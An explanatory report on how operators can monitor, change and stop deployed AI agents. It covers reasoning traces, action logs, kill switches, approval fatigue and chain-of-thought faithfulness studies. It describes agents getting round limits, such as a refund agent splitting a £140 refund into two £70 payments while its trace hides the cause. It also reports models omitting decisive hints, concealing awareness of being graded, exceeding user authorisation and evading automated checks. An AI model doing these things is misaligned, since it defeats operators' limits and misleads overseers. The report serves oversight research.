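# Inspecting, Changing and Stopping Deployed AI Agents

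## How an agent runs and what operators may want to see, change or stop

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model can act through other programs as well as write text. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, search records and move money, often with nobody watching each step. The person or organisation that runs a deployed agent is its operator. Regulators, researchers and AI companies urge operators to keep the ability to see why an agent acts as it does, to change its behaviour, and to stop it in an emergency. What each of these involves depends on how the agent works, especially on which piece of software does what.

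In an invented example, an online kitchen goods retailer uses an agent that reads complaints from a support inbox, looks up the orders, issues refunds through an outside payment service and emails the customers. The agent may refund up to £100 by itself, but staff must approve anything larger. The payment service collects refund requests and pays them out every hour. On busy days the agent hands part of the inbox to helper agents. All of this, including the helpers and any refund requests in the payment queue, is a workflow.

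### The loop

The model turns text into more text. A provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, usually runs it on its own servers. Around the model sits the harness, an ordinary program that feeds the model its context, carries out its tool calls and holds its permissions. At the retailer, the harness holds the key to the payment account. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and the retailer's agent would follow the same one:

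1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions (here the refund policy), a description of each tool, and the new message. A customer writes that a £38 kettle arrived cracked, and attaches a photo.
2. The harness sends this context to the model. The model writes a reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer or action, which researchers also call its chain of thought. Then it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the inputs for it: look up order 88213.
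3. The harness carries out the call. The order database returns the price, a delivery date three days ago and no earlier refund.
4. The harness adds this result to the context and sends everything back to the model, which now requests a refund of £38. The harness checks the sum against the £100 limit and forwards the request to the payment service, which accepts it.
5. The cycle repeats for the email, and ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

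A model's output becomes an action only when the harness carries it out. Even if the model writes a perfect refund request, no money moves until the harness sends it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness is therefore the natural place for a check. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the operator can attach code that blocks a tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic, this code is part of the operator's own program and stays outside the model's context.

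The model also does nothing between requests. Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, so the loop ends when the harness stops sending requests.

Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, outside the harness's control. One request can set off several searches or program runs there before the operator's harness receives anything, so the operator cannot intervene between them.

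An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single run, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When the context fills up, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The model's context at step 200 can therefore differ a good deal from what happened in steps 1 to 199.

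### Four records of one run

People who say that they can "see the agent's reasoning" may have any of four different texts in mind. For the cracked kettle they might look like this:

| Record | What produces it | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model, as it works | "Delivered three days ago, inside the 30-day window. £38, under the limit. Photo shows a crack by the handle. He also mentions a late delivery last year. Voucher? Policy has nothing on that. Refund in full." |
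| Reasoning summary | Often a second model, run by the provider | "Checked the order against the refund policy and approved a full refund for a damaged item." |
| Action log | The harness | 10:02:07, issue refund, order 88213, £38.00, accepted, reference 5512; similar lines for the lookup and the email |
| Later explanation | The model, in a new request, after someone asks | "I refunded the kettle because the photo showed damage in transit and the order qualified under our policy." |

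The summary leaves out the voucher. That hardly matters here, but a summary could also leave out something a reviewer needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that summarising can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can add coherence that the original lacked. Products differ in which records they expose, but with the large hosted models, a summary is commonly the closest an operator gets to the original reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model summarises Claude's reasoning, and the operator receives the full reasoning only in encrypted form, which the harness passes back unread. OpenAI's hosted models work similarly, but operators get the raw trace from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

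The later explanation deserves the most suspicion. Nothing in the trace supports the words "in transit" in the table. When a manager asks the agent why it acted, the harness makes a new request, and the model composes an answer from the text in that request, which may not include the original reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the company's older o3 and o4-mini models lose their reasoning after each turn of a conversation. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* instructs developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given its final message. The agent has no private memory of its motives, so an explanation produced under those conditions is a reconstruction, though it may well be right.

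The action log is the only record that does not depend on what the model writes about itself. If the agent's account of whether a refund went out differs from the log, operators should trust the log. However, the log doesn't show why the agent acted, and it covers only what passed through the harness.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports what actually caused the decision. Monitorability is the degree to which a human or machine reading the trace can predict or detect a given behaviour, whether or not the trace is a full explanation. A trace can be good in one respect and poor in the other. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Researchers have sometimes conflated the two, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists several tests of faithfulness that people had proposed as a stand-in for monitorability.

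Suppose a customer wants £140 back for a coffee machine and threatens to post a bad review. The agent's trace reads: "£140 is over the limit. Two refunds of £70 would not need approval. She has shopped here for nine years, so do that." Staff run the case again several times without the nine years, and the agent still splits the refund. When they remove the threat instead, it asks for approval. The threat caused the split but does not appear in the trace, so the trace is unfaithful about the cause. It is still monitorable for the behaviour, because anyone who reads traces for attempts to get round the limit will catch this one immediately. A manager who believed the stated reason would hide customers' histories from the agent, which would not fix the problem.

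Evidence from real models is less clear. Li and colleagues gave a model factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to authority. A monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones on a small set of cases. Seven analyses of the model's internals then failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the faithfulness of the traces is unverified, not disproved. The monitor's success is also weak evidence that the traces are faithful, because a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well.

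The same team also found a case where a monitor failed despite some evidence that the model's written reasoning was faithful. They had a model, DeepSeek-14B, look for security flaws in code. When they neutralised an internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised random signals. This is modest evidence that the step the model wrote down played some part in its answer. A jury of three other models then graded the analyses, given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. It chose exactly the right grade 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always guessing the most common grade.

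Monitorability therefore depends on both the behaviour being monitored and who is reading the trace, so the claim "our agent's reasoning is monitorable" is incomplete unless it specifies both. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores two components of monitorability separately. Legibility is whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains everything a human would need to reach the same output. Neither score shows whether the trace is faithful. For example, the coffee-machine trace is easy to follow, and a reader could use it to arrive at the two refunds without learning about the threat.

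### Who can see, change and stop

Seeing covers the four records and any tests an operator runs on them. Changing covers the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and settings, and the model itself. It includes rollback, which means restoring an earlier version of any of these or of a data record. Stopping means preventing further actions.

A change to a running agent often happens in two places. When someone changes a Codex agent's permissions mid-job, the new setting takes effect in the harness, which also adds a message to the context to inform the model. Only the setting enforces the restriction, so an operator who changes just the wording of the instructions does not restrict the agent. Even the setting may cover less than it seems to. Bolin notes that the sandbox Codex describes to the model covers only the harness's own command-line tool, and that tools from outside servers have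 to enforce their own limits.

No single party can fully inspect, change and stop an agent. The provider serves the model, so it decides how much of the reasoning leaves its servers, and it can retrain or withdraw the model. The operator controls the harness, so it sets the instructions and permissions, keeps the action log and decides whether to carry out each call. A cloud host that rents machines to the operator can switch them off or cut their network connection, but it may not know which refunds were under way. Users can do only what the operator's interface allows, which might include approving an action or interrupting the agent. The retailer's customers have no such controls and can only reply to the email.

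The roles sometimes merge. A programmer who runs Codex on a laptop is both operator and user, and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines becomes its own provider. Control can also extend to parties outside these roles. The retailer's payment service is not the provider, operator, host or user, but it holds the queue of payments. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, counts this division of control among the main difficulties with agents, because stopping the activity at one point may leave it running at another.

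### Degrees of stopping, and the safe state

An emergency stop, or kill switch, is a mechanism that halts an agent or workflow without the agent's cooperation. Operators will often want something gentler. They can throttle the agent, for instance to ten refunds an hour, to give staff time to investigate. They can pause it, so that it takes no further steps but keeps its context, or redirect it mid-job, for example by telling it to keep reading complaints but issue no refunds. They can also terminate it, which ends the run, and withdraw its credentials so that the payment service rejects any further requests from it. Operators can then try to reverse what the agent did. Strictly speaking, this is repair, but people who press a stop button usually want it as well. Some actions can't be reversed: the retailer may be able to cancel a refund that is still in the queue, but it cannot unsend an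 email.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ladder of this kind for large groups of agents trading with one another. It starts with rate limits on particular fast-moving agents and goes up to a pause on all non-essential activity. Full operation resumes only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Perez distinguishes soft stops, which reduce an agent's permissions or access to tools, from hard stops, which revoke its identity and all its authorisations.

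Blocking a single tool call is weaker than any of these because the loop keeps going. The model receives a rejection message and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. For example, an agent blocked from sending a £140 refund may try to send two £70 refunds. Tomašev and colleagues therefore ask for ways to stop both single actions and the whole run, and for reliable tracking of every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated.

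It also matters what condition a stop leaves things in. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez observes that it hardly specifies what counts as one. A workable definition is a condition in which nothing harmful continues and people can inspect, repair or resume the work, and stopping the agent may fall far short of that.

Suppose someone at the retailer notices at 10:40 that the agent has been refunding orders twice, and shuts down the harness. The model receives no more requests, but the payment service still pays out everything in its queue at 11:00, including the duplicates, and the helper agents on other machines keep working through their share of the inbox. Some customers have a refund but no email. If staff restart the agent, it may find complaints still marked as open and refund them again. To reach a safe state,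 the retailer would have to hold the payment queue, halt the helpers and list how far each case had got. Saving the agent's session helps with the list, because resuming the session restores what the agent had read and done. Staff would still have to check with the payment service whether the 11:00 payment went out.

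## What operators can see and do in today's products

The product the kitchen retailer bought partly determines whether it could hold its payment queue, halt the helpers and work out what had happened. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 prominent agents on 45 points, including how users approve actions, follow a run and stop it. The agents include chat products such as ChatGPT Agent, agents that operate a web browser, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The index uses public information and corrections that developers sent by email, up to the end of December 2025.

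### What the documentation promises

Ten of the 30 agents show detailed traces of their actions and their reasoning. Another six show summarised reasoning without tool call details. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a rate limit. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public sources whether a customer can monitor an individual run.

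Even the ten probably don't all show the raw reasoning trace, because nearly all the indexed agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose providers now release at most a summary of it.

Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others act autonomously but have none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let the customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. If the retailer used such a platform, halting the refund agent would also halt the one that answers questions about deliveries. Staff might well hesitate to do that when they only suspect a problem, even though stopping the agent would help most at that point.

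How much users can intervene during a run also depends on the agent. Users of five of the 30 agents, including the browser agents Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, cannot easily intervene or steer until the agent finishes. Breeze asks for approval by default, but customers can set it to start automatically when certain data changes, and it can then work in the background without approval.

Staufer and colleagues studied documentation and did not test the agents, so their study cannot establish whether any of these controls work. Some of the twenty documented stops could, for example, end the model's loop but leave every queued refund in place. The four products without a documented stop may have one that the developer describes only to customers. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The study also excludes agents that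 companies build for internal use and agents for a single field, such as legal analysis.

At the cutoff, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user by default before it edited a file or ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check became the default for most of those decisions in August 2026, for new sessions on the company's main subscription plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Operators who want to approve each action themselves now have to choose that setting.

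### How much reasoning the providers release

Claude's reasoning has become harder to see. According to an older version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its reasoning in full. Customers who needed the same from the Claude 4 models had to contact the sales team. Today no setting returns the full reasoning. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 return a summary unless the operator turns it off. Later models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return a summary only if the operator asks for it, and otherwise return an empty field.

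OpenAI also sends summaries only on request, and its *Reasoning models* adds that an organisation may have to verify its identity first. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complained that summaries from the older o3 models were missing even when requested. OpenAI replied that this was known behaviour and happened particularly when the request included tools. Agents depend on tools, so their operators were the most likely to notice the gap. By then, OpenAI had improved the summaries for its GPT-5 models.

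Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which each reasoning step comes with an encrypted signature and an optional summary that may be empty.

| Model | Original reasoning | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Not available | On request with newer models, by default up to Opus 4.6 | Comes with each block of reasoning |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Not available | On request, for models that support it | On request |
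| Gemini | Not available | Optional, sometimes empty | Comes with each step |
| gpt-oss on the operator's own machines | Available | Up to the operator | Unnecessary |

The providers give brief reasons for this. Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of the model's reasoning "while preventing misuse", and OpenAI cites safety. OpenAI gave a fuller account in 2024, when it launched o1, its first reasoning model. It wanted the option of monitoring the model's reasoning, so it did not want to train that reasoning to comply with its policies, and it did not want users to see reasoning without such training. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage. A rival could use raw reasoning to train its own model. Because OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning, only OpenAI can monitor it, not its customers.

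An operator can archive the agent's messages and tool calls, as well as its reasoning summaries if the operator asks for them at the time. It can also record how many tokens (small chunks of text) the model used for reasoning, which OpenAI reports even when it hides the reasoning text. The count doesn't explain why the agent acted, but it might help staff decide where to look. If a routine refund usually takes 300 tokens of reasoning and one took 30,000, something about that case was unusual.

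Operators send the encrypted copy back to continue a conversation, and Google Cloud rejects requests to some Gemini models if the copy is missing. Anthropic's copies work only with the model that produced them and certain others. Copies from some of its newest models also work only in the same account or a linked one. If the operator changes an earlier message before sending the copy back, the request may fail. Anthropic's servers can decrypt the copy, so a saved copy might still be useful in an investigation if Anthropic agreed to help.

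Summaries of a model's reasoning can be incomplete, because Anthropic may encrypt parts of the reasoning for safety reasons, and the operator gets no readable text for those parts. Operators can't rely on asking the model to write its reasoning into the answer instead, because several Claude models may refuse. Newer models also write progress updates between tool calls for whoever is watching, such as "Order is within 30 days. Issuing the refund." Anthropic distinguishes these updates from reasoning, but when the operator turns summaries on, both arrive in the same format with no label to tell them apart. An archive labelled "reasoning" may therefore contain many of these updates.

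### What belongs in an action log

Operators have more control over the action log, because their own harness writes it. They can't rely on the provider to supply one if they don't keep it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models, reports that the company sees individual tool calls but has no reliable way to group separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so it cannot reconstruct the whole run.

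OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use to record what their software does, publishes conventions for logging AI agents. They divide a run into timed steps called spans, with one for the agent's work as a whole and one for each model request and tool call. Each span records when the step began and ended and which step triggered it. If helper agents pass the span identifiers along, an investigator can trace a refund from the helper that issued it to the agent that delegated the work. Standard fields record the agent's name, the conversation, the model, the tool, the token counts and any error.

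In the 2025 versions of these conventions, message text and the inputs and results of tool calls are optional because they may contain sensitive data. With only the standard fields, the retailer's log would show that the agent called the refund tool at 10:02:07 and that the call succeeded, but not that the refund was £38 or that it went to order 88213. Staff need those details to find duplicate refunds, so the retailer should turn on logging of the refund tool's inputs and results and restrict who can read them.

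The retailer would also need some log entries specific to its business. Staff investigating the split £140 refund will want to know which version of the refund policy the agent had in its context, what the harness's limit was at the time, and whether a person, an automated check or a standing rule allowed the call. The payment service's reference number lets them compare the log with a record the retailer does not control.

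Records kept outside the product do not always identify the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Six of the 30 agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so it may be impossible to tell their visits from those of human customers in a site's logs.

### How many organisations could stop an agent

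A product's stop button is of little use if nobody in the company knows where it is. ISACA, an association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, asked more than 3,400 professionals in its 2026 AI Pulse Poll how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 56% did not know, 32% said within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. In the European part of the poll, which covered 681 people in February, 59% did not know and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour.

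Respondents who don't know the answer may still work for organizations that can stop a problem, because many respondents work in audit or privacy and a colleague in engineering may know. But the person who discovers a problem often can't stop it, and finding a colleague who can takes time. Even an hour would be too slow for the retailer, since the payment service sends out the duplicate refunds 20 minutes after someone notices them.

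The 32% is not very reassuring either, because it reflects what people believe about their organisation, and ISACA did not ask them to demonstrate it. The question also covered AI systems in general, and a chatbot that only answers questions is easier to halt than an agent with helpers and queued payments.

In the same poll, only 43% of respondents were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators. Some 36% said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect, and 20% did not know how humans oversee AI decisions.

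Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, reports that six in ten organisations cannot quickly terminate a misbehaving agent and that 55% cannot cut an AI system off from the wider network. Its head of security, Frank Balonis, presented the figures in an article for the news site TechInformed. He says that 56% to 59% of organisations have adopted monitoring and similar measures, while 37% to 40% have adopted kill switches and other means of containment. It is quite plausible that companies invest in monitoring agents before they invest in ways to stop them. But the exact percentages deserve little weight, because Balonis gives no sample size and doesn't define "quickly", and the article goes on to recommend the kind of control over data that his company sells.

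### How people supervise agents in practice

Usage records don't depend on what respondents know or will admit, though the best ones come from a single product. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

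Anthropic believes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but harder tasks could explain part of this pattern, because Anthropic also found that people interrupt more as tasks become more complex.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of the interruptions by reason, and most were not emergencies. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The higher interruption rate among experienced users is decent evidence that they monitor the agent, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a dangerous command in time.

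Supervision by interruption also requires someone to be present. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so a programmer can easily wait for it. But the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This kind of supervision hardly exists for agents that work unattended, as the retailer's agent does when it works through its inbox.

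The study's evidence on other companies' agents is more limited. Claude judged from individual tool calls that 73% had some human involvement and only 0.8% were irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). These are a model's estimates and may miss reviews that take place later in the customer's own systems. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often undo mistakes. Customer service, the retailer's field, made up no more than a few per cent.

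### Approval fatigue

Operators can instead have a person approve every action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem of approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" enough times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic reported there that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. These rates alone do little to prove approval fatigue, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

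In a more informative experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

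Fatigue accounts for only part of this. Testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own to lose, and people may take more care with their company's database. But the rate would have to rise a lot before per-action approval became a dependable safeguard.

Putting a person behind the automated check would have raised the total caught in this experiment only from 937 to 943, because humans caught just six commands that the check let through. The person may also become less vigilant because they rely on the check, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's figures, cites a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues. When an automated aid failed to raise an alert, the people using it missed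 41% of the anomalies, compared with 3% among people who had no aid.

The automated check also misses some dangerous actions, and the share it misses depends on the test. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user had authorised. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. After improvements in 2026, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had devised to get past it.

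Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users choose the mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

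People may do better when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, which suggests that they read the plans. The essay infers that humans are good at judging an agent's overall direction, but the figure doesn't quite support that, since someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed finished code from AI agents in open-source projects and completed 11,429 reviews in total. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to 0.79 in the tenth where they had the most.

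Over the same months, approval of human-written code in those projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents received updates during the period, so their code may have improved, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which suggests they were reading less carefully. Even so, with an approval rate of 37%, they were far from approving everything.

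None of these studies gave people an agent's reasoning to read, so they don't show whether it would help reviewers catch more. The closest evidence comes from the design of Anthropic's automated check, which reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When the developers also gave it the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, it became worse at recognising actions that went too far. Anthropic thinks that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. The test set was small, and people may respond differently from the check, which is a model. But a manager who reads a fluent justification for two £70 refunds before looking at the refunds could be misled in the same way.

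## Do reasoning traces report what caused a decision?

A manager who reads an agent's reasoning usually wants to know why the agent acted. A fluent trace appears to explain this, but the explanation is hard to check because the reader would need to know the real cause from another source. Researchers therefore either introduce a cause themselves and see whether the trace mentions it, or damage the trace and see whether the model's answer changes.

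### Planting a hint

A hint experiment usually works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say A.
2. Ask the same question in a fresh conversation, but add a hint that points to a different option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Read the traces from those cases, normally with a second model as the judge, and count how many mention the hint.

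The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = switched cases whose trace mentions the hint ÷ all switched cases

Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 60 of 200 questions, and its trace mentions the professor in 15 of those cases. The rate is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. It excludes the other 140 questions because the model did not switch on them.

Models don't always answer a question the same way twice, so some of the 60 switches may have nothing to do with the hint. Switches to unhinted options help estimate how many. If the model switched to one of the two remaining options on 20 questions, that is about 10 for each option, so about 10 of the switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. Excluding those gives 15 ÷ 50, or 30%.

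Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the experiment in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Turpin's team rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the position, and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

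In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that had learned to reason at length before answering. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the researchers used six kinds of hint. The mildest was a user's polite suggestion. Another was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, followed by the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, its trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

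Chua and Evans found that R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no such reasoning training, so the training seems to help. But R1's rate was only 39% in a different test, so a single faithfulness rate means little without the details of the test.

### Results on current models

During 2025, Anthropic concluded that hint experiments no longer worked on its models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of the model, Anthropic wrote that the model used hints much less, and in some settings "essentially not at all". In the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, it wrote that it no longer had a usable measure of faithfulness.

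The 2026 replication *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* found that this was a mistake. It used an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to test 30 models, all of which still followed hints. The newer Claude models followed wrong hints less than the older ones did, but Fable 5 followed them more than any other Claude model tested. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful.

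All 30 models mentioned a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap may arise because a model given a correct hint can solve the problem on its second attempt without relying on the hint. Excluding questions that the model sometimes got right without help reduced the gap to 19 points. The higher rate for wrong hints is mildly reassuring, because reviewers most need to see the influences that could lead a model to a wrong answer.

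The judge could read only summaries of the reasoning from the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models. GPT-5.6's raw traces may mention hints that the summaries omit. This makes little practical difference to an operator, who also gets only the summary.

The results also depend heavily on which model judges the traces. In the replication, R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and it appeared far more faithful. When Claude 3 Opus judged the traces instead of Claude Opus 4.8, R1's measured faithfulness fell to about the published level. In one disputed case, R1 worked through a contract law question, settled on B, and added that the question's metadata also gave B. Claude 3 Opus judged that R1 had relied on the metadata, while Opus 4.8 judged that R1 had used it only as confirmation. Both readings are defensible. The exact rates are therefore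 not very reliable, but the finding that models often leave out a decisive hint has held for several years and across many models.

Models also leave things out of their reasoning traces that no researcher planted. According to a summary by the company blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports signs that the model recognised it was being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where it was at high risk of gaming its grader. The model almost never wrote this down, and Anthropic found it only by examining the model's internals. In real deployment, the rate was around 3%.

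A low score in a hint experiment is good evidence that traces omit causes of the kind the researchers planted. A high score is weaker evidence that traces are accurate because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a trace could mention the hint and still leave out other causes or include steps that played no part in the decision. The questions are also artificially easy, since a model can copy the answer it was given without reasoning, whereas an agent planning a long job may have to work things out in its trace.

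### Removing and corrupting steps

The second kind of experiment tests whether the model uses what it has written. If the answer depends on the trace, damaging the trace should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues introduced several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They corrupted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, or cut it short and asked for an answer. Models often still gave their original answer. Barez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that larger models can be less faithful than smaller ones.

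Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, applied a simple version of this to ten large models. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and measured how often the answer changed, which they call the necessity rate. They also tested whether each sentence alone was enough to recover the answer, and shuffled the sentences to see whether their order mattered. The table gives some of their necessity rates, with the average for six small models of up to 8 billion parameters for comparison.

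| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | School maths problems | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% | Not reported |
| Six small models | 8% | 55% | Not reported |

Basu and Chakraborty call most of this reasoning "decorative", but their results don't quite justify the word. In one of their maths problems, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Claude wrote that 9 eggs remain and that 9 × 2 = 18. When the researchers deleted either line, Claude still answered $18, but any capable model can redo that sum from the question. The test therefore shows that Claude didn't need the deleted line, but not whether Claude used it when it was there.

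The retailer would have the same problem. Suppose staff delete the words "Delivered three days ago, inside the 30-day window" from the kettle trace, and the agent still issues the refund. The delivery date may still matter a great deal to the decision, because the agent can read it in the order record, which is still in its context. To find out whether it does, staff would have to change the date in the record.

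Results from the small models support this reading. These models usually can't do the whole calculation at once, so they need their written steps, and removing one step changes the answer more than half the time. They hardly need the steps for film reviews, where a single word like "slow" can determine the answer.

The test is still useful to operators because it costs about $1 to $2 per model per task and needs no access to the model's internals. With hosted models such as GPT-5.4, however, the provider keeps the raw trace, so the test can cover only reasoning that the model writes where the customer can read it.

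### Measuring confidence instead of answers

Damage to a trace may weaken a model's confidence without changing its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a measure that picks this up, called Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). It uses logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it chooses one. First they compute how far the right answer is ahead:

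margin = (highest score of a correct token − highest score of a wrong token) ÷ S

S is the typical spread of that model's scores, which makes margins comparable between models. Then they corrupt one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs", delete everything after it, and compute the margin again:

NLDD = (original margin − margin after corruption) ÷ |original margin| × 100

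If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. A value near zero means damaging the reasoning made little difference. A negative value means the damage raised the model's confidence in the right answer.

On school maths, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both scored about 96, and Gemma-2-9B scored 61.5. On logic puzzles about imaginary creatures, DeepSeek scored 84.3, Llama 20.6 and Gemma −52.5, even though Gemma answered 99% of the puzzles correctly. Gemma evidently did not need its written reasoning on the puzzles, and the reasoning may even have got in the way. Nobody could have learned this from Gemma's accuracy or from reading the traces.

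Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through a trace, after which steps contribute little. Their results only partly support this. On the logic puzzles, the most influential step for two of the three models was the last one, and for DeepSeek on maths it was the fifth of eight. The design also makes the position of a step hard to interpret, because corrupting a step removes all the later ones. A low score may mean that the model ignored the step or that the earlier steps were already enough. The study used 100 examples per task and models much smaller than those behind current agents, so it is more useful as a method than as evidence about today's products.

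Barez and colleagues raise another difficulty with all such tests. A model would not normally produce a trace with a missing or false line, so if the answer changes, the cause may be the oddness of the text rather than the loss of that step.

The experiments suggest that models depend on their traces most when a task is too hard to do without them. This is a problem for operators because most of an agent's decisions are routine, like the refund for the kettle, and traces are probably weakest as evidence of what caused those. Even on hard tasks, better performance with reasoning doesn't prove that the words in the trace matter. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, apparently because the extra tokens let them do more computation.

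### Incomplete or unfaithful?

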